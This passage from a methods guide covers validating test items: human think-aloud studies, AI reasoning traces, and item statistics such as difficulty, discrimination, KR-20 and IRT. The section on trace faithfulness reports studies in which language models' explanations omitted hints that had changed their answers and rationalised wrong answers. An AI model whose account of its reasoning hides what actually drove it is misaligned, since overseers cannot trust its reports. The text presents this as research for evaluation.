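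*Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020) counted such cases in a real medical test. Each item describes a patient and a new finding, and test-takers rate whether the finding makes a diagnosis, test or treatment more or less appropriate, from −2 to +2. An answer earns full credit if it matches the experts' most common choice, and partial credit if it matches a minority of experts. The researchers had 209 Australian medical students write down their reasoning for each answer, and compared it with the experts' reasoning.

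Of the 1,679 answers with full credit, six came from faulty reasoning, as did four of the 700 with partial credit and 312 of the 315 with no credit. These results may overstate how closely scores matched reasoning. One researcher classified all the explanations, apparently with no second coder, and a student can justify a lucky choice in writing. The team had also removed or modified items on which the experts were divided.

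The explanations still exposed a faulty item. It described a man with three days of stomach pain and asked whether relief from antacids made it more or less appropriate to examine his stomach with a camera. The experts' usual answer was "much less appropriate". Many students assumed that the pain kept coming back, which would justify the examination, and got no credit. The team revised the item to say that he had never had similar pain before. Wan and colleagues say these students reasoned correctly, yet their totals include only three such answers in the whole study. This is another reason not to take the percentages too literally.

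### A biology test and 86 interviews

Interviews can also show which strategies go with success across a whole test. Cromley, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *What Cognitive Interviewing Reveals about a New Measure of Undergraduate Biology Reasoning*, studied a test of deductive reasoning in biology. The test uses material students have not been taught, so they must draw conclusions from what they read instead of recalling a lecture. The team interviewed 86 undergraduates and compared what each student said on questions they got right with what they said on questions they got wrong. This controls for differences between students, such as how talkative they are.

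| Kind of thinking | Linked to right answers | Not linked to right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Local and global inferences | Inferences that need outside knowledge |
| Knowledge | Information from earlier in the test | Knowledge from before the test, vocabulary |
| Reading strategies | Summarizing, paraphrasing, skimming, noting how the text is organized | Most others |
| Test-taking strategies | Noting that a passage had not mentioned something | All others |

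Students also said more often before wrong answers that they did not understand something. Cromley and colleagues consider all this strong evidence of validity. The results for inference and prior knowledge fit the construct well. If vocabulary or remembered facts had been associated with correct answers, the test would have measured something other than reasoning from new material.

The reading strategies are harder to interpret. Summarizing may help people answer, but students who already understand a passage will also find it easier to summarize. If summarizing does help, part of the score reflects reading skill, and the developers must decide whether that belongs in the construct. Noticing that a passage does not mention something can be either a trick for eliminating options or sound deduction, since a conclusion that rests on unstated information does not follow from the text.

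### When speech reports thought

All these studies assume that people can report their own thinking, which many psychologists have doubted. In 1923, Karl Lashley wrote that introspection could "make the preliminary survey" but that objective measurement had to follow. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people explaining their behavior afterwards were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced it.

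Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that such failures came from asking the wrong question. In their theory, people can report the information they are attending to, which is held in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks people about something they never attended to, such as the cause of a preference, they have to infer an answer, which may be wrong.

The theory distinguishes three levels of report. At the first, people say thoughts that are already in words, such as "six sixes are thirty-six". At the second, they put something nonverbal into words, such as a mental picture of packs on a counter. At the third, they report only certain kinds of thought or explain themselves, which requires extra thinking. Talking should change how people solve a problem only if they are told to report information they would not otherwise attend to. Interviewers therefore say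 "tell me what you are thinking" and avoid "tell me why".

Think-aloud reports omit some thinking. With practice, steps become automatic and leave little in short-term memory, so an adult who looks at the pen question may just say "seven". The lack of explanation does not show that the adult skipped the intended reasoning.

Ericsson and Simon wanted researchers to treat speech like any other data and ask what process could have produced it, rather than take it as a direct view of the mind. A person who says yes when asked whether they broke a problem into smaller goals gives weak evidence, because they could easily say it without recalling how they solved the problem. The evidence is stronger if they immediately name a specific goal that fits both the problem and their other behavior, since it is hard to explain how they could do so unless they had used that goal.

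The education researcher Peter Smagorinsky later objected that speaking takes thinking to "a new level of articulation", so a transcript is more than a record of existing thoughts. Ericsson and Simon (1998) replied in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* by contrasting thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thinking. This answers part of the objection, but whether people think aloud without describing or explaining when someone is listening is an empirical question.

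### Whether talking changes the answers

In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) described two ways a verbal report can fail. It can be reactive, which means talking changes how the person solves the problem. It can also be inaccurate, because it omits thoughts or includes some that never occurred. They tested for reactivity on four tasks by comparing people who thought aloud with people who worked in silence.

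Talking made no significant difference to accuracy on anagrams or visual pattern puzzles. On mental addition of three three-digit numbers, it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. This is consistent with the theory, because people need short-term memory to hold the partial sums. The fourth task was to choose the better of two gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 (worth $2.21 on average) and a 54% chance of $4.30 (worth $2.32). Talking raised accuracy on this task by 20 percentage points, although the theory predicted no effect. Talking also generally slowed people down.

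Each comparison involved only six people who talked and six who worked in silence, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. But the results for the gambles show that a task can meet the theory's conditions and still be reactive. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers should test for such effects in each setting. They also found that, on all four tasks, people forgot or invented a considerable amount when they reported their thinking afterwards. Follow-up questions are therefore less reliable for reconstructing how someone solved a problem, though they are still useful for finding out how that person read a word.

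Later evidence is more favorable. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no sign that asking people to think aloud changes their behavior. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues also ran what was, as far as they knew, the largest think-aloud experiment ever. Participants played the Game of 24 online, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to combine four numbers into 24. Of the 700 participants, 640 received instructions to think aloud and 60 did not. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

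People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% of the same problems for those who didn't. If talking had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.067), so the experiment neither establishes an effect nor rules one out. There is stronger evidence that talking slowed people down. Those who talked took 125.1 seconds on average, about 6% longer than the 117.7 seconds the others took (p = 0.008). With a three-minute limit, the slower pace could by itself have led people to solve slightly fewer problems.

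For someone checking test items, it matters more whether talking changes which problems are hard. The team tested this by correlating the success rates on each problem between groups. The correlation was 0.83 between two groups that both talked and 0.79 between a group that talked and one that did not, a difference well within chance. The experiment therefore gives no sign that talking changed which problems were hard.

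People solved only 20% of the problems that require division, compared with 59% of the others. Unlike the scores, the recordings showed that 47% of those who failed on the division problems had never tried dividing. A low score on these items may therefore mean that a person did not think of division, even if they know how to divide.

The main practical difficulties were that people fell silent and that coding the recordings took a long time. The team discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task, even though the program told people to speak up when they went quiet. Two researchers took over eight hours on average to code 50 recordings as diagrams of the steps people tried. At that rate, the 4,947 recordings that remained would take 816 hours. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded them all in under two hours for $74. Its diagrams matched the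 researchers' less closely than the researchers' matched each other, so they are better suited to finding patterns across thousands of attempts than to judging a single person's route.

### Interviews and AI benchmarks

The Game of 24 is also a popular test of reasoning in language models, so although this study was about people, it was in effect a think-aloud study of an AI benchmark task. It is unclear how many benchmark developers have interviewed test takers to check their items. Many have had people take the test for comparison with models, but these baselines record only whether people answered correctly, not how they reached their answers.

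Interviews with people would be useful even for a test that only models will take, because a person who misreads an ambiguous question or notices that a needed fact is missing has found a fault that affects any test taker. But people cannot reveal shortcuts that only a model would take, such as recalling an item from millions of web pages, so developers need evidence about the models to find those.

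### Reaching the same answer by another process

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, looks like a think-aloud transcript, and developers can easily collect it for every item. A trace for the pen question might include the step that Maya needs a seventh pack because six packs contain only 36 pens.

Ericsson and Simon's argument does not apply to models' reasoning traces, because it depends on a theory of human short-term memory. A model processes the text it has already written, so the trace can affect the answer. But the model also does a great deal of calculation that it never writes down, and there is no comparable theory of which parts end up in the text.

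In the review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027, first posted in 2025), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin warns against assuming that human-like answers come from human-like processes. Lin uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases where a model produces the expected answer by a different process from the one assumed in interpreting the score. Lin compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's unintended movements.

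Lin gives an example of a model reaching right answers in an unintended way. In a set of tests about what other people know and believe, LLaMA2-70B did badly on most tasks but beat both humans and GPT-4 on a difficult one about social blunders. Its high score came from a fixed tendency to answer that the speaker had not known some fact, which was always the correct answer on that task. When researchers added stories implying that the speaker did know, the model still tended to give the same answer.

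GPT-4 showed the opposite fault on the same kind of question. It often gave no definite answer when asked directly whether the speaker knew, but it answered correctly when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or did not. It could draw the inference but lost marks for responding too cautiously. Both misleading cases in the pen-question table therefore occur in models too.

How much a model's process matters depends on the claim. If developers claim only that a model answers a certain kind of question correctly, its process can be unfamiliar as long as it also works on new questions of that kind. A calculator does not do long division as a child does, but its answers are still reliable. If developers claim that the model reasons as people do, correct answers alone cannot establish the claim. Lin similarly asks for more evidence when researchers say that a model simulates people or explains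 human thinking than when they use it as a tool. Most benchmark claims need to meet only the weaker standard, which still requires evidence that the process works beyond the items tested.

### Model traces are too coherent

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of human and model reports in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise, from arithmetic stories to open-ended cases such as working out why a friend is slow to answer messages. People recruited online produced 1,346 think-aloud transcripts, and 15 models produced 450 traces. GPT-4.1 then rated each text for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or working backward, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

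The models' traces contained every element that people used, but models and people differed when the answer was wrong. The table gives average ratings, adjusted for text length.

| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

When people went wrong, their reasoning usually sounded less coherent and they talked more about their own limits, but models' wrong traces were almost as coherent as their right ones. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may produce consistent text by default, so a trace can read well even when its reasoning has failed. Coherence is therefore poor evidence that a model used the intended reasoning. A lack of checking is a better warning sign, because models checked their work far less in wrong traces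 than in right ones.

Other factors may explain part of these differences. People were speaking and models were writing, and speech is naturally more broken up. GPT-4.1 did the rating, and a language model may rate fluent prose as coherent even when the reasoning is not. Both people and models also checked their work less, or reasoned less step by step, on some kinds of problem. If they also made more mistakes on those problems, the kind of problem may explain some of the contrast between right and wrong answers.

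Models are also too coherent when they imitate people. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a novice and produce the student's next remark. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model set out the whole problem and its solution. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before, and giving it more information about the problem made this worse.

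The model also greatly overestimated the students, who got about 36% of the steps right. It put their average chance of success at 69%, or 83% when it had more information. The experiment shows that developers cannot save money by replacing interviewees with a model like this one, because it leaves out the confusion that interviews are meant to find. The experiment does not test the traces that a model writes when solving problems for itself.

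### Testing whether a trace is faithful

A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a cue to the prompt that might sway the answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models several solved examples before each question, with the options ordered so that the right answer was always (A). In another version, the prompt suggested a wrong answer. These cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the cue and often gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

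Those models are long out of date, but newer models trained to reason at length have the same weakness. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer in the prompt and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Omissions on this scale would seriously distort a count of intended and unintended routes. Suppose a model gets 100 items right, 20 of them only because the prompt accidentally gives the answer away. If its traces reveal this a quarter of the time, a reader finds five such items and concludes that 95 answers came from sound reasoning, when the true number is 80. Multiplying the five by four isn't a reliable correction, because the rate for planted hints may not apply to the shortcuts in ordinary benchmarks. But a trace that mentions a shortcut is much stronger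 evidence that the model used one than a trace that mentions none is that it didn't.

Another test is to alter the trace. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short and checked whether the model's answer changed. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the model probably did not need the missing part. If the answer changes, it depended at least partly on the trace. Neither result shows whether the written steps describe everything that influenced the answer.

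Li and colleagues point out that such tests evaluate a whole trace at once, and propose altering a single step instead. In the pen question, a researcher could change "six packs make 36" to "six packs make 42" and let the model continue. If the model still answers 7 without noticing the error, that step probably had little influence on the answer. Li and colleagues note that psychologists treated human reports similarly, classifying each statement and comparing it with an independent record of the process. In Russo's experiments, for example, that record came from a camera that tracked where people were looking.

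Traces may also reveal less over time, because recent models solve more problems without visible reasoning.

### Checks that do not rely on self-report

Developers can learn how a model reaches its answers without asking it to explain them, by altering the item and observing how the answers change. For each alteration, they can predict whether and how the answer should change if the model is using the intended method, and a model using a shortcut will often deviate from that prediction.

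| Alteration | In the pen question | Result if the model uses the intended route |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the question | Show only 6, 6.67, 7 and 8 | About a quarter of such items right, by guessing |
| Reword it | "Maya needs 40 pens. They come in packs of six." | Same answer |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Maya becomes Omar, and the pens are blue | Same answer |
| Change a relevant detail | Maya needs 50 pens | The new right answer, 9 |

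Removing the question tests whether the options give the answer away. In the pen question they might, because 6.67 suggests a division with a remainder, and 7 is the nearest whole number. On 100 items with four options each, guessing gives 25 right answers on average, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. A model that gets 40 right without seeing the questions is clearly not just guessing.

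That result shows that the model can answer some items without the question, but not that it ignores the question when it has one. Similarly, a student who could guess an answer may still work it out. The model may also have inferred the missing question from the options, as often happened with TruthfulQA. A result near 25 rules out strong clues in the options, but the question itself may still contain a shortcut. Developers can remove other parts of an item in the same way. If a model answers a question about a photograph equally well without the photograph, the item does not test whether it can interpret images.

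Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on its meaning or on its exact words. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. In other studies, small changes in the format of a prompt shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, though a typical shift may be much smaller. A developer who tests only one wording cannot tell how much of the score depends on that wording.

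Some answers will change by chance, because many models generate text partly at random. Developers therefore need to run the original wording more than once for comparison. They should also count changes in both directions. Suppose a model loses 20 items after rewording and gains 10. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time, so the overall drop could easily be luck. But if repeating the original wording changes only five answers, the 30 changes after rewording may still matter.

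A model that gives the same answer to every wording of a question may not have used the intended reasoning. For example, someone who rounds 6.67 to 7 will do so however the pen question is phrased. If a model scores lower after rewording, it may have memorized the original, or the new version may be less clear. Giving both versions to people helps distinguish these explanations, because people should also find an unclear version harder.

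Changing an irrelevant detail tests whether the model can distinguish relevant details from irrelevant ones. If it answers correctly for Maya but not for Omar, or uses the price of the pens in its calculation when the question mentions it, the original score overstated its ability. A change is irrelevant only if the right answer stays the same, which is easy to misjudge. Lin lists cases in which models failed questions about a character's beliefs after researchers made a closed container transparent. This change may alter the right answer, because the character can now see what is inside. The failures suggest that the models answered as if the story were the familiar version, without working out what the character could know.

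Relevant changes are especially informative when each route leads to a different answer. With 38 pens, the right answer is still 7, so a model that has only memorized the original answer is marked correct. With 50 pens, the division gives 8.33. A model that rounds up because Maya needs whole packs answers 9, one that rounds to the nearest whole number answers 8, and one that repeats the original answer gives 7. If the options are 7, 8, 8.33 and 9, the model's choice shows the developers which route it probably took.

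The 50-pen version also lets developers use traces without trusting them. If a trace for the original question contains the step "6.67 rounds to 7", the developers can suspect ordinary rounding and use the 50-pen version to test for it. If the original trace refers to whole packs but the model answers 8 to the 50-pen version, the trace probably did not describe a rule that the model applies.

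## How item difficulty and discrimination are calculated

Developers can calculate item statistics for thousands of items at once from the marks that test takers have already received, whereas interviews and altered questions take time for every item. Benchmark developers have borrowed the two basic statistics, item difficulty and item discrimination, from human testing. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026), for example, takes its definitions from a 1991 textbook by Ebel and Frisbie.

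### The response matrix

The calculation starts from a response matrix, a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each item. Each cell holds a 1 for a right answer or a 0 for a wrong one. This invented example has six models and five items.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
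| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **p** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | |

Item difficulty, p, is the share of test takers who answer the item correctly. Five of the six models solve item 1, so its p is 5/6, or 0.83. If an item allows partial credit, p is the average score divided by the highest possible score. The name is confusing because a high p means an easy item. Some charts reverse the scale, including one in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, so readers need to check which end is hard.

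Items 3 and 5 both have a p of 0.50 but differ in discrimination, which measures how strongly success on an item is associated with success on the other items. The three models that solve item 3 average 3 marks on the other four items, compared with 1.67 for the three that fail it. The three that solve item 5 are the best model, a middling one and one of the two weakest.

### Comparing the top and bottom groups

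The oldest measures of discrimination compare two groups. Developers rank the test takers by score and take equal groups from the top and the bottom. If each group has n members, of whom U in the upper group and L in the lower group answer the item correctly, the discrimination index is

D = (U − L) / n.

The discrimination index runs from −1 to 1. Larger high-scoring and low-scoring groups differ less in ability, while smaller ones include fewer test takers. The usual compromise is to put 27% of test takers in each group. Linacre (2002), in *Item Discrimination Indices*, credits that figure to the psychologist Truman Kelley.

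Suppose ten models take a benchmark and score 40, 45, 50 and so on up to 85 on all the items except one. The six strongest models answer the remaining item correctly. Since 27% of ten is 2.7, the developers compare the top three models with the bottom three. All of the top three answered the item correctly and none of the bottom three did, so D is 1. If the model that scored 80 had answered incorrectly and the one that scored 45 had answered correctly, D would be (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

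D measures how much more often an item favors the stronger model than the weaker one when each top model is paired with each bottom model. The top three and bottom three models form nine such pairs. In the version with the slip, the item favors the stronger model in four pairs (two right at the top times two wrong at the bottom) and the weaker model in one. The difference is three pairs out of nine, which is again 0.33. Findley (1954), in *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics*, justified mathematically the use of such differences to measure how effectively an item discriminates.

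Teachers can calculate D by hand. The University of Delaware's *Item Analysis of Classroom Tests* has them compare the ten highest-scoring test papers with the ten lowest. But D leaves out the middle scores, which in the example belong to four of the ten models. Anyone with a computer can use all the scores instead.

### The point-biserial correlation

The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary correlation between two columns of numbers when one of them contains only zeros and ones. For an item, it is

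r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p)),

where M₁ is the average score of the test takers who got the item right, M₀ is the average of those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores, which measures how spread out they are.

The ten models have a mean score of 62.5 and a standard deviation of 14.36. The six that got the item right average 72.5, and the four that got it wrong average 47.5. With a p of 0.6,

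r = (25 / 14.36) × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.85.

Now suppose the answer key is wrong for this item. The six strongest models still give the correct answer but are marked wrong, and the four weakest happen to give the answer in the key. Then p is 0.4, M₁ is 47.5 and M₀ is 72.5, so r is −0.85. A strongly negative r is therefore a reason to check the key.

If the model that scored 80 gets a correctly keyed item wrong and the one that scored 45 gets it right, M₁ falls to 66.7, M₀ rises to 56.25, and r drops from 0.85 to 0.36. With so few test takers, two unexpected answers can change an item's statistics this much.

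### Why the item is left out of the total

The scores in this example exclude the item itself, so r is an item-rest correlation. Some test developers instead correlate each item with the full total, as *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* (2026) does for a computer science test. The problem with the full total is that it includes the item's own point, so each item is correlated partly with itself.

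Item 5 in the matrix shows the effect. The models that solve it have an average total of 3, and those that fail it average 2.67, which gives an r of 0.11. This correlation is positive only because the total includes item 5. On the other four items, the models that solve item 5 average 2 and the rest average 2.67, so r is −0.22.

The distortion shrinks as a test gets longer. If k items are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each still has a correlation of 1/√k with the total, which is 0.45 for five items, 0.22 for 20 and 0.03 for 1,000. On the 20-item benchmark, an item unrelated to the others could therefore pass a common cut-off of 0.20.

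### Very easy and very hard items

An item separates two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. If five of ten models solve an item, it separates 5 × 5 = 25 of the 45 possible pairs. If nine solve it, it separates nine pairs, and if all ten solve it, it separates none. The table gives the highest possible r for the ten evenly spaced models. An item reaches this maximum when every model that gets it right has a higher score than every model that gets it wrong.

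| p | Pairs separated | Highest possible r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Undefined |

The table is symmetrical, so an item with a p of 0.1 has the same maximum as one with a p of 0.9. The maximum is very low when p is near 0 or 1. If 99 of 100 evenly spaced models solve an item and only the weakest fails, r is 0.17. A developer who discards every item below 0.20 would lose this one, although it ranks the models as well as an item of that difficulty can. The University of Delaware guide therefore recommends that teachers compare D with the maximum for an item of that difficulty. It rates an item as very discriminating if D is near the maximum, and weak if D is about a quarter of it.

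Guessing raises the ideal p, the share of test takers who answer an item correctly. If guessers get a quarter of the answers right and half the test takers answer an item correctly, fewer than half can actually solve it. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses* reproduces the ideal values that the psychometrician Frederic Lord calculated in 1952, which are 0.74 for items with four options, such as the pen question, and 0.85 for true/false items.

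A sound item can therefore have a low r just because of which models took it. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise points out that correctly specified items may discriminate little when their difficulty does not match the models. In a saturated benchmark, nearly every item is too easy for the models. Very easy and very hard items can still be worth keeping if the blueprint needs them for coverage.

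### What the wrong options add

A response matrix of ones and zeros doesn't show which wrong answer each test taker gave. For multiple-choice items, developers can get this information by listing how many test takers chose each option and how well those test takers did on the other items. Here is that list for the ten models' answers to the pen question.

| Option | Models that chose it | Their average on the other items |
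|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 47.5 |
| 6.67 | 0 | – |
| 7 | 6 | 72.5 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The keyed option should have the highest average. If a wrong option has a higher one, strong test takers prefer it, and the reason needs investigating. If the key had listed 6 here, this table would have indicated that 7 was probably the right answer, while r alone would have shown only that the item had a problem.

No model chose 6.67 or 8, so the item effectively has two options for these models, and a model that guessed between 6 and 7 would be right half the time. The University of Delaware guide suggests examining options that no one chooses and perhaps replacing them. A popular wrong option can also be informative. All four models that failed chose 6, which suggests that they made the same mistake of rounding down.

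*ADAGE* (2026), a benchmark that tests analogical reasoning with proverbs, measures how far models agree on their mistakes. For each item, it calculates the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular of the three wrong options. The average was above 0.50 even in Amharic, where models did little better than guess, and the paper concludes that the options expose weaknesses the models share. But the comparison value of 0.33, which assumes an even spread, is too low. If ten models choose at random among three wrong options, the most popular one gets 49% of the choices on average, because random choices rarely split evenly. A figure slightly over 0.50 would therefore be weak evidence of a shared weakness. The same tabulation also showed that Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, chose option D 89.6% of the time, largely regardless of the question.

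Developers can run a similar analysis on items without listed options by grouping identical wrong answers. If many strong models independently give the same wrong number, the item is worth rechecking.

### Rules of thumb from human testing

The usual cut-offs come from exams taken by people. In a 1954 paper on classroom tests, Robert Ebel regarded a D of 0.4 or more as high and one under 0.2 as low. The University of Washington's scoring service rates an item-rest correlation above 0.30 as good and one below 0.10 as poor. Questions on Alberta's high school graduation exams must have a correlation of at least 0.20 and a p between 0.30 and 0.85, according to *Robustness of Lord's Formulas for Item Difficulty and Discrimination Conversions* (Dawber, Rogers and Carbonaro, 2009). The computer science study labels a question good if its correlation exceeds 0.2 and its p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

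None of these numbers follows from a theory of what makes an item valid. University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* recommends at least 0.29 in a class of about 50 and more than 0.20 in a class of about 100. This rule has a clearer basis, because the values are close to 2/√n, roughly the point at which a correlation among n test takers is too large to attribute to chance. The rule therefore checks whether an item discriminates at all, which takes a higher r to show in a small class.

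Typical values also depend on who takes the test. Dawber's 2004 thesis, also titled *Robustness of Lord's Formulas for Item Difficulty and Discrimination Conversions*, explains that a wider range of ability raises the correlation. *Validity evaluation of a mock examination including multimedia-assisted items* reports on a practice exam that 515 people took for the Korean nursing license. Correlations averaged 0.22 for text items, and the highest was 0.41. According to the University of Washington guide, values seldom exceed 0.50. People preparing for the same license have had similar training, while a sample of models may include small, old ones as well as the latest. An r of 0.30 may therefore be respectable for a nursing class but mediocre for a mixed set of models.

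### From single items to the whole test

Item statistics also determine a test's internal consistency, the degree to which its items rank test takers in the same way. For items marked right or wrong, the standard measure is KR-20, named after formula 20 in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson. If a test has k items and the totals have variance s²,

KR-20 = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²).

Σp(1 − p) is the sum of the item variances. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total scores, s², equals this sum, and KR-20 is 0. If the same models tend to succeed on many items, some totals become very high and others very low, so s² grows and KR-20 approaches 1. Cronbach's alpha also covers items with partial credit, and it equals KR-20 when every item is scored right or wrong.

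For the five-item matrix, the item variances add up to 1.08 and the totals have a variance of 2.14, so KR-20 is 1.25 × (1 − 1.08 / 2.14), or 0.62. Without item 5, the item variances add up to 0.83 and the totals have a variance of 2.22, so KR-20 rises to 0.83. Shortening a test usually makes it less consistent, but scores on item 5 were negatively correlated with the total on the other four items.

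Discrimination enters the formula through s, the standard deviation of the totals, which equals the sum over all items of √(p(1 − p)) times the item's correlation with the full total. Items that discriminate well therefore spread the totals and raise KR-20, and items of medium difficulty do so more than very easy or hard ones.

According to the University of Washington guide, the best standardized tests have an alpha of 0.90 or above. Large benchmarks can reach that level even when their items are weakly correlated, because alpha rises with the number of items. For k items with equal variance and an average correlation of r̄, alpha equals kr̄ / (1 + (k − 1)r̄). If the average correlation is 0.1, alpha is 0.69 for 20 items and 0.99 for 1,000.

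A high alpha doesn't show that a test measures only one thing. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 items measure algebra and the other 500 measure spelling, with correlations of 0.1 between items in the same half and none between the halves. The average correlation is then about 0.05, and alpha is still 0.98. A higher alpha doesn't always mean better data, either. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of language models that imitate survey respondents, warns that alpha can be high because the simulated people are stereotypically consistent and vary less than real ones.

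### The item response curve

Both p and r describe an item and a particular group of test takers together. Hambleton and Jones (1993), in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*, call this dependence the main shortcoming of the classical statistics. Item response theory (IRT) tries to separate the two by modeling the chance that a test taker of ability θ answers an item correctly. Its two-parameter version is

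P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty *b* is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is 50%, so here a higher number means a harder item. The discrimination *a* determines how steeply the chance rises around that point. Ability is usually scaled so that the group's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.

| a | Chance one unit below b | Chance at b | Chance one unit above b |
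|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |

When *a* is low, the curve is almost flat. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which fits such curves to language models, interprets this as a sign that even some strong models fail the item. A three-parameter version adds a floor, *c*, for guessing. If *c* is 0.25, the weakest test takers still have about a 25% chance of answering correctly, and those whose ability equals *b* have a 62.5% chance. Some formulas, including the one in *The MIR 2018 Exam*, a study of a medical exam, also multiply *a* by 1.7, so values of *a* from different studies may be on different scales.

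The curve also shows why an item's difficulty should be close to the ability of its test takers. In the two-parameter model, an item's information about ability is a²P(1 − P). When a is 1, this is 0.25 for an AI model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, b, but only 0.045 for one three units above or below it. The item therefore gives about 5.5 times as much information about the first model as about the second.

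Lord worked out approximate links between these parameters and the classical statistics. They use the biserial correlation, which treats right and wrong answers as the two sides of a cut through a continuous, normally distributed performance. If B is the biserial correlation and z is the point on the normal curve with the share of wrong answers below it, then

a ≈ B / √(1 − B²) and b ≈ z / B.

An item with a p of 0.6 and a point-biserial correlation of 0.40 has a z of −0.25, because 40% of a normal curve lies below that value, and a biserial correlation of 0.51. This gives a b of about −0.5, which makes the item slightly easier than average, and an a of 0.59. Multiplying a by 1.7 to match the formula for P(θ) above gives almost exactly 1. A higher r makes the curve steeper, and a higher p moves it toward lower ability.

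The formulas assume that ability is normally distributed and that nobody guesses. The formula for *b* also assumes that all items discriminate equally. Dawber and colleagues simulated tests that broke some of these conditions. The formulas recovered *a* quite well for items with low to moderate discrimination, whatever the distribution of ability, and they recovered *b* quite well for the usual range of difficulty. Results from two real exams agreed with the simulations. But in *Approximate Functional Relationship between IRT and CTT Item Discrimination Indices*, Kulas, Smith and Xu regard Lord's equation for *a* as purely conceptual. They fitted a replacement that uses the item-rest correlation and takes difficulty into account.

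The formulas break down for the ten-model item. Its point-biserial correlation of 0.85 corresponds to a biserial correlation of 1.08, but no true correlation can exceed 1. IRT software would also have trouble estimating a, because every model at 60 or above answers correctly and every model below 60 answers incorrectly. The best-fitting curve is a vertical step, with an infinite a. Linacre notes that programs for the two-parameter model limit estimates to keep them from growing indefinitely.

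Flat curves cause the opposite problem. In the Korean nursing exam, the highest estimate of b was 27.35, or 27 standard deviations above the average candidate. The lowest estimate of a was 0.05, and the lowest p was 0.21. If all three values belong to the same item, the estimate of b makes sense, because a curve that flat takes about 27 units to rise from 21% to 50%. But it is not a useful measure of how hard the question is. This happened even with 515 test takers, far more than most benchmarks have.

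IRT also assumes that a single ability accounts for the answers, which is a stronger assumption than the classical statistics make. When that assumption fails, the IRT parameters can be as misleading as p and r. The computer science study had enough students for IRT but used the classical measures, partly because they perform about as well on most real data.

### A classical analysis of MMLU and MMLU-Pro

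The position paper on item-level data comes with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 benchmark items. The team used it to calculate p and the item-rest correlation for two sets of items. One had 567 MMLU items, answered by 66 models from before November 2023. The other had 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, answered by 72 models from after June 2024. The table groups the items by p.

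| p | MMLU items | Average r | MMLU-Pro items | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
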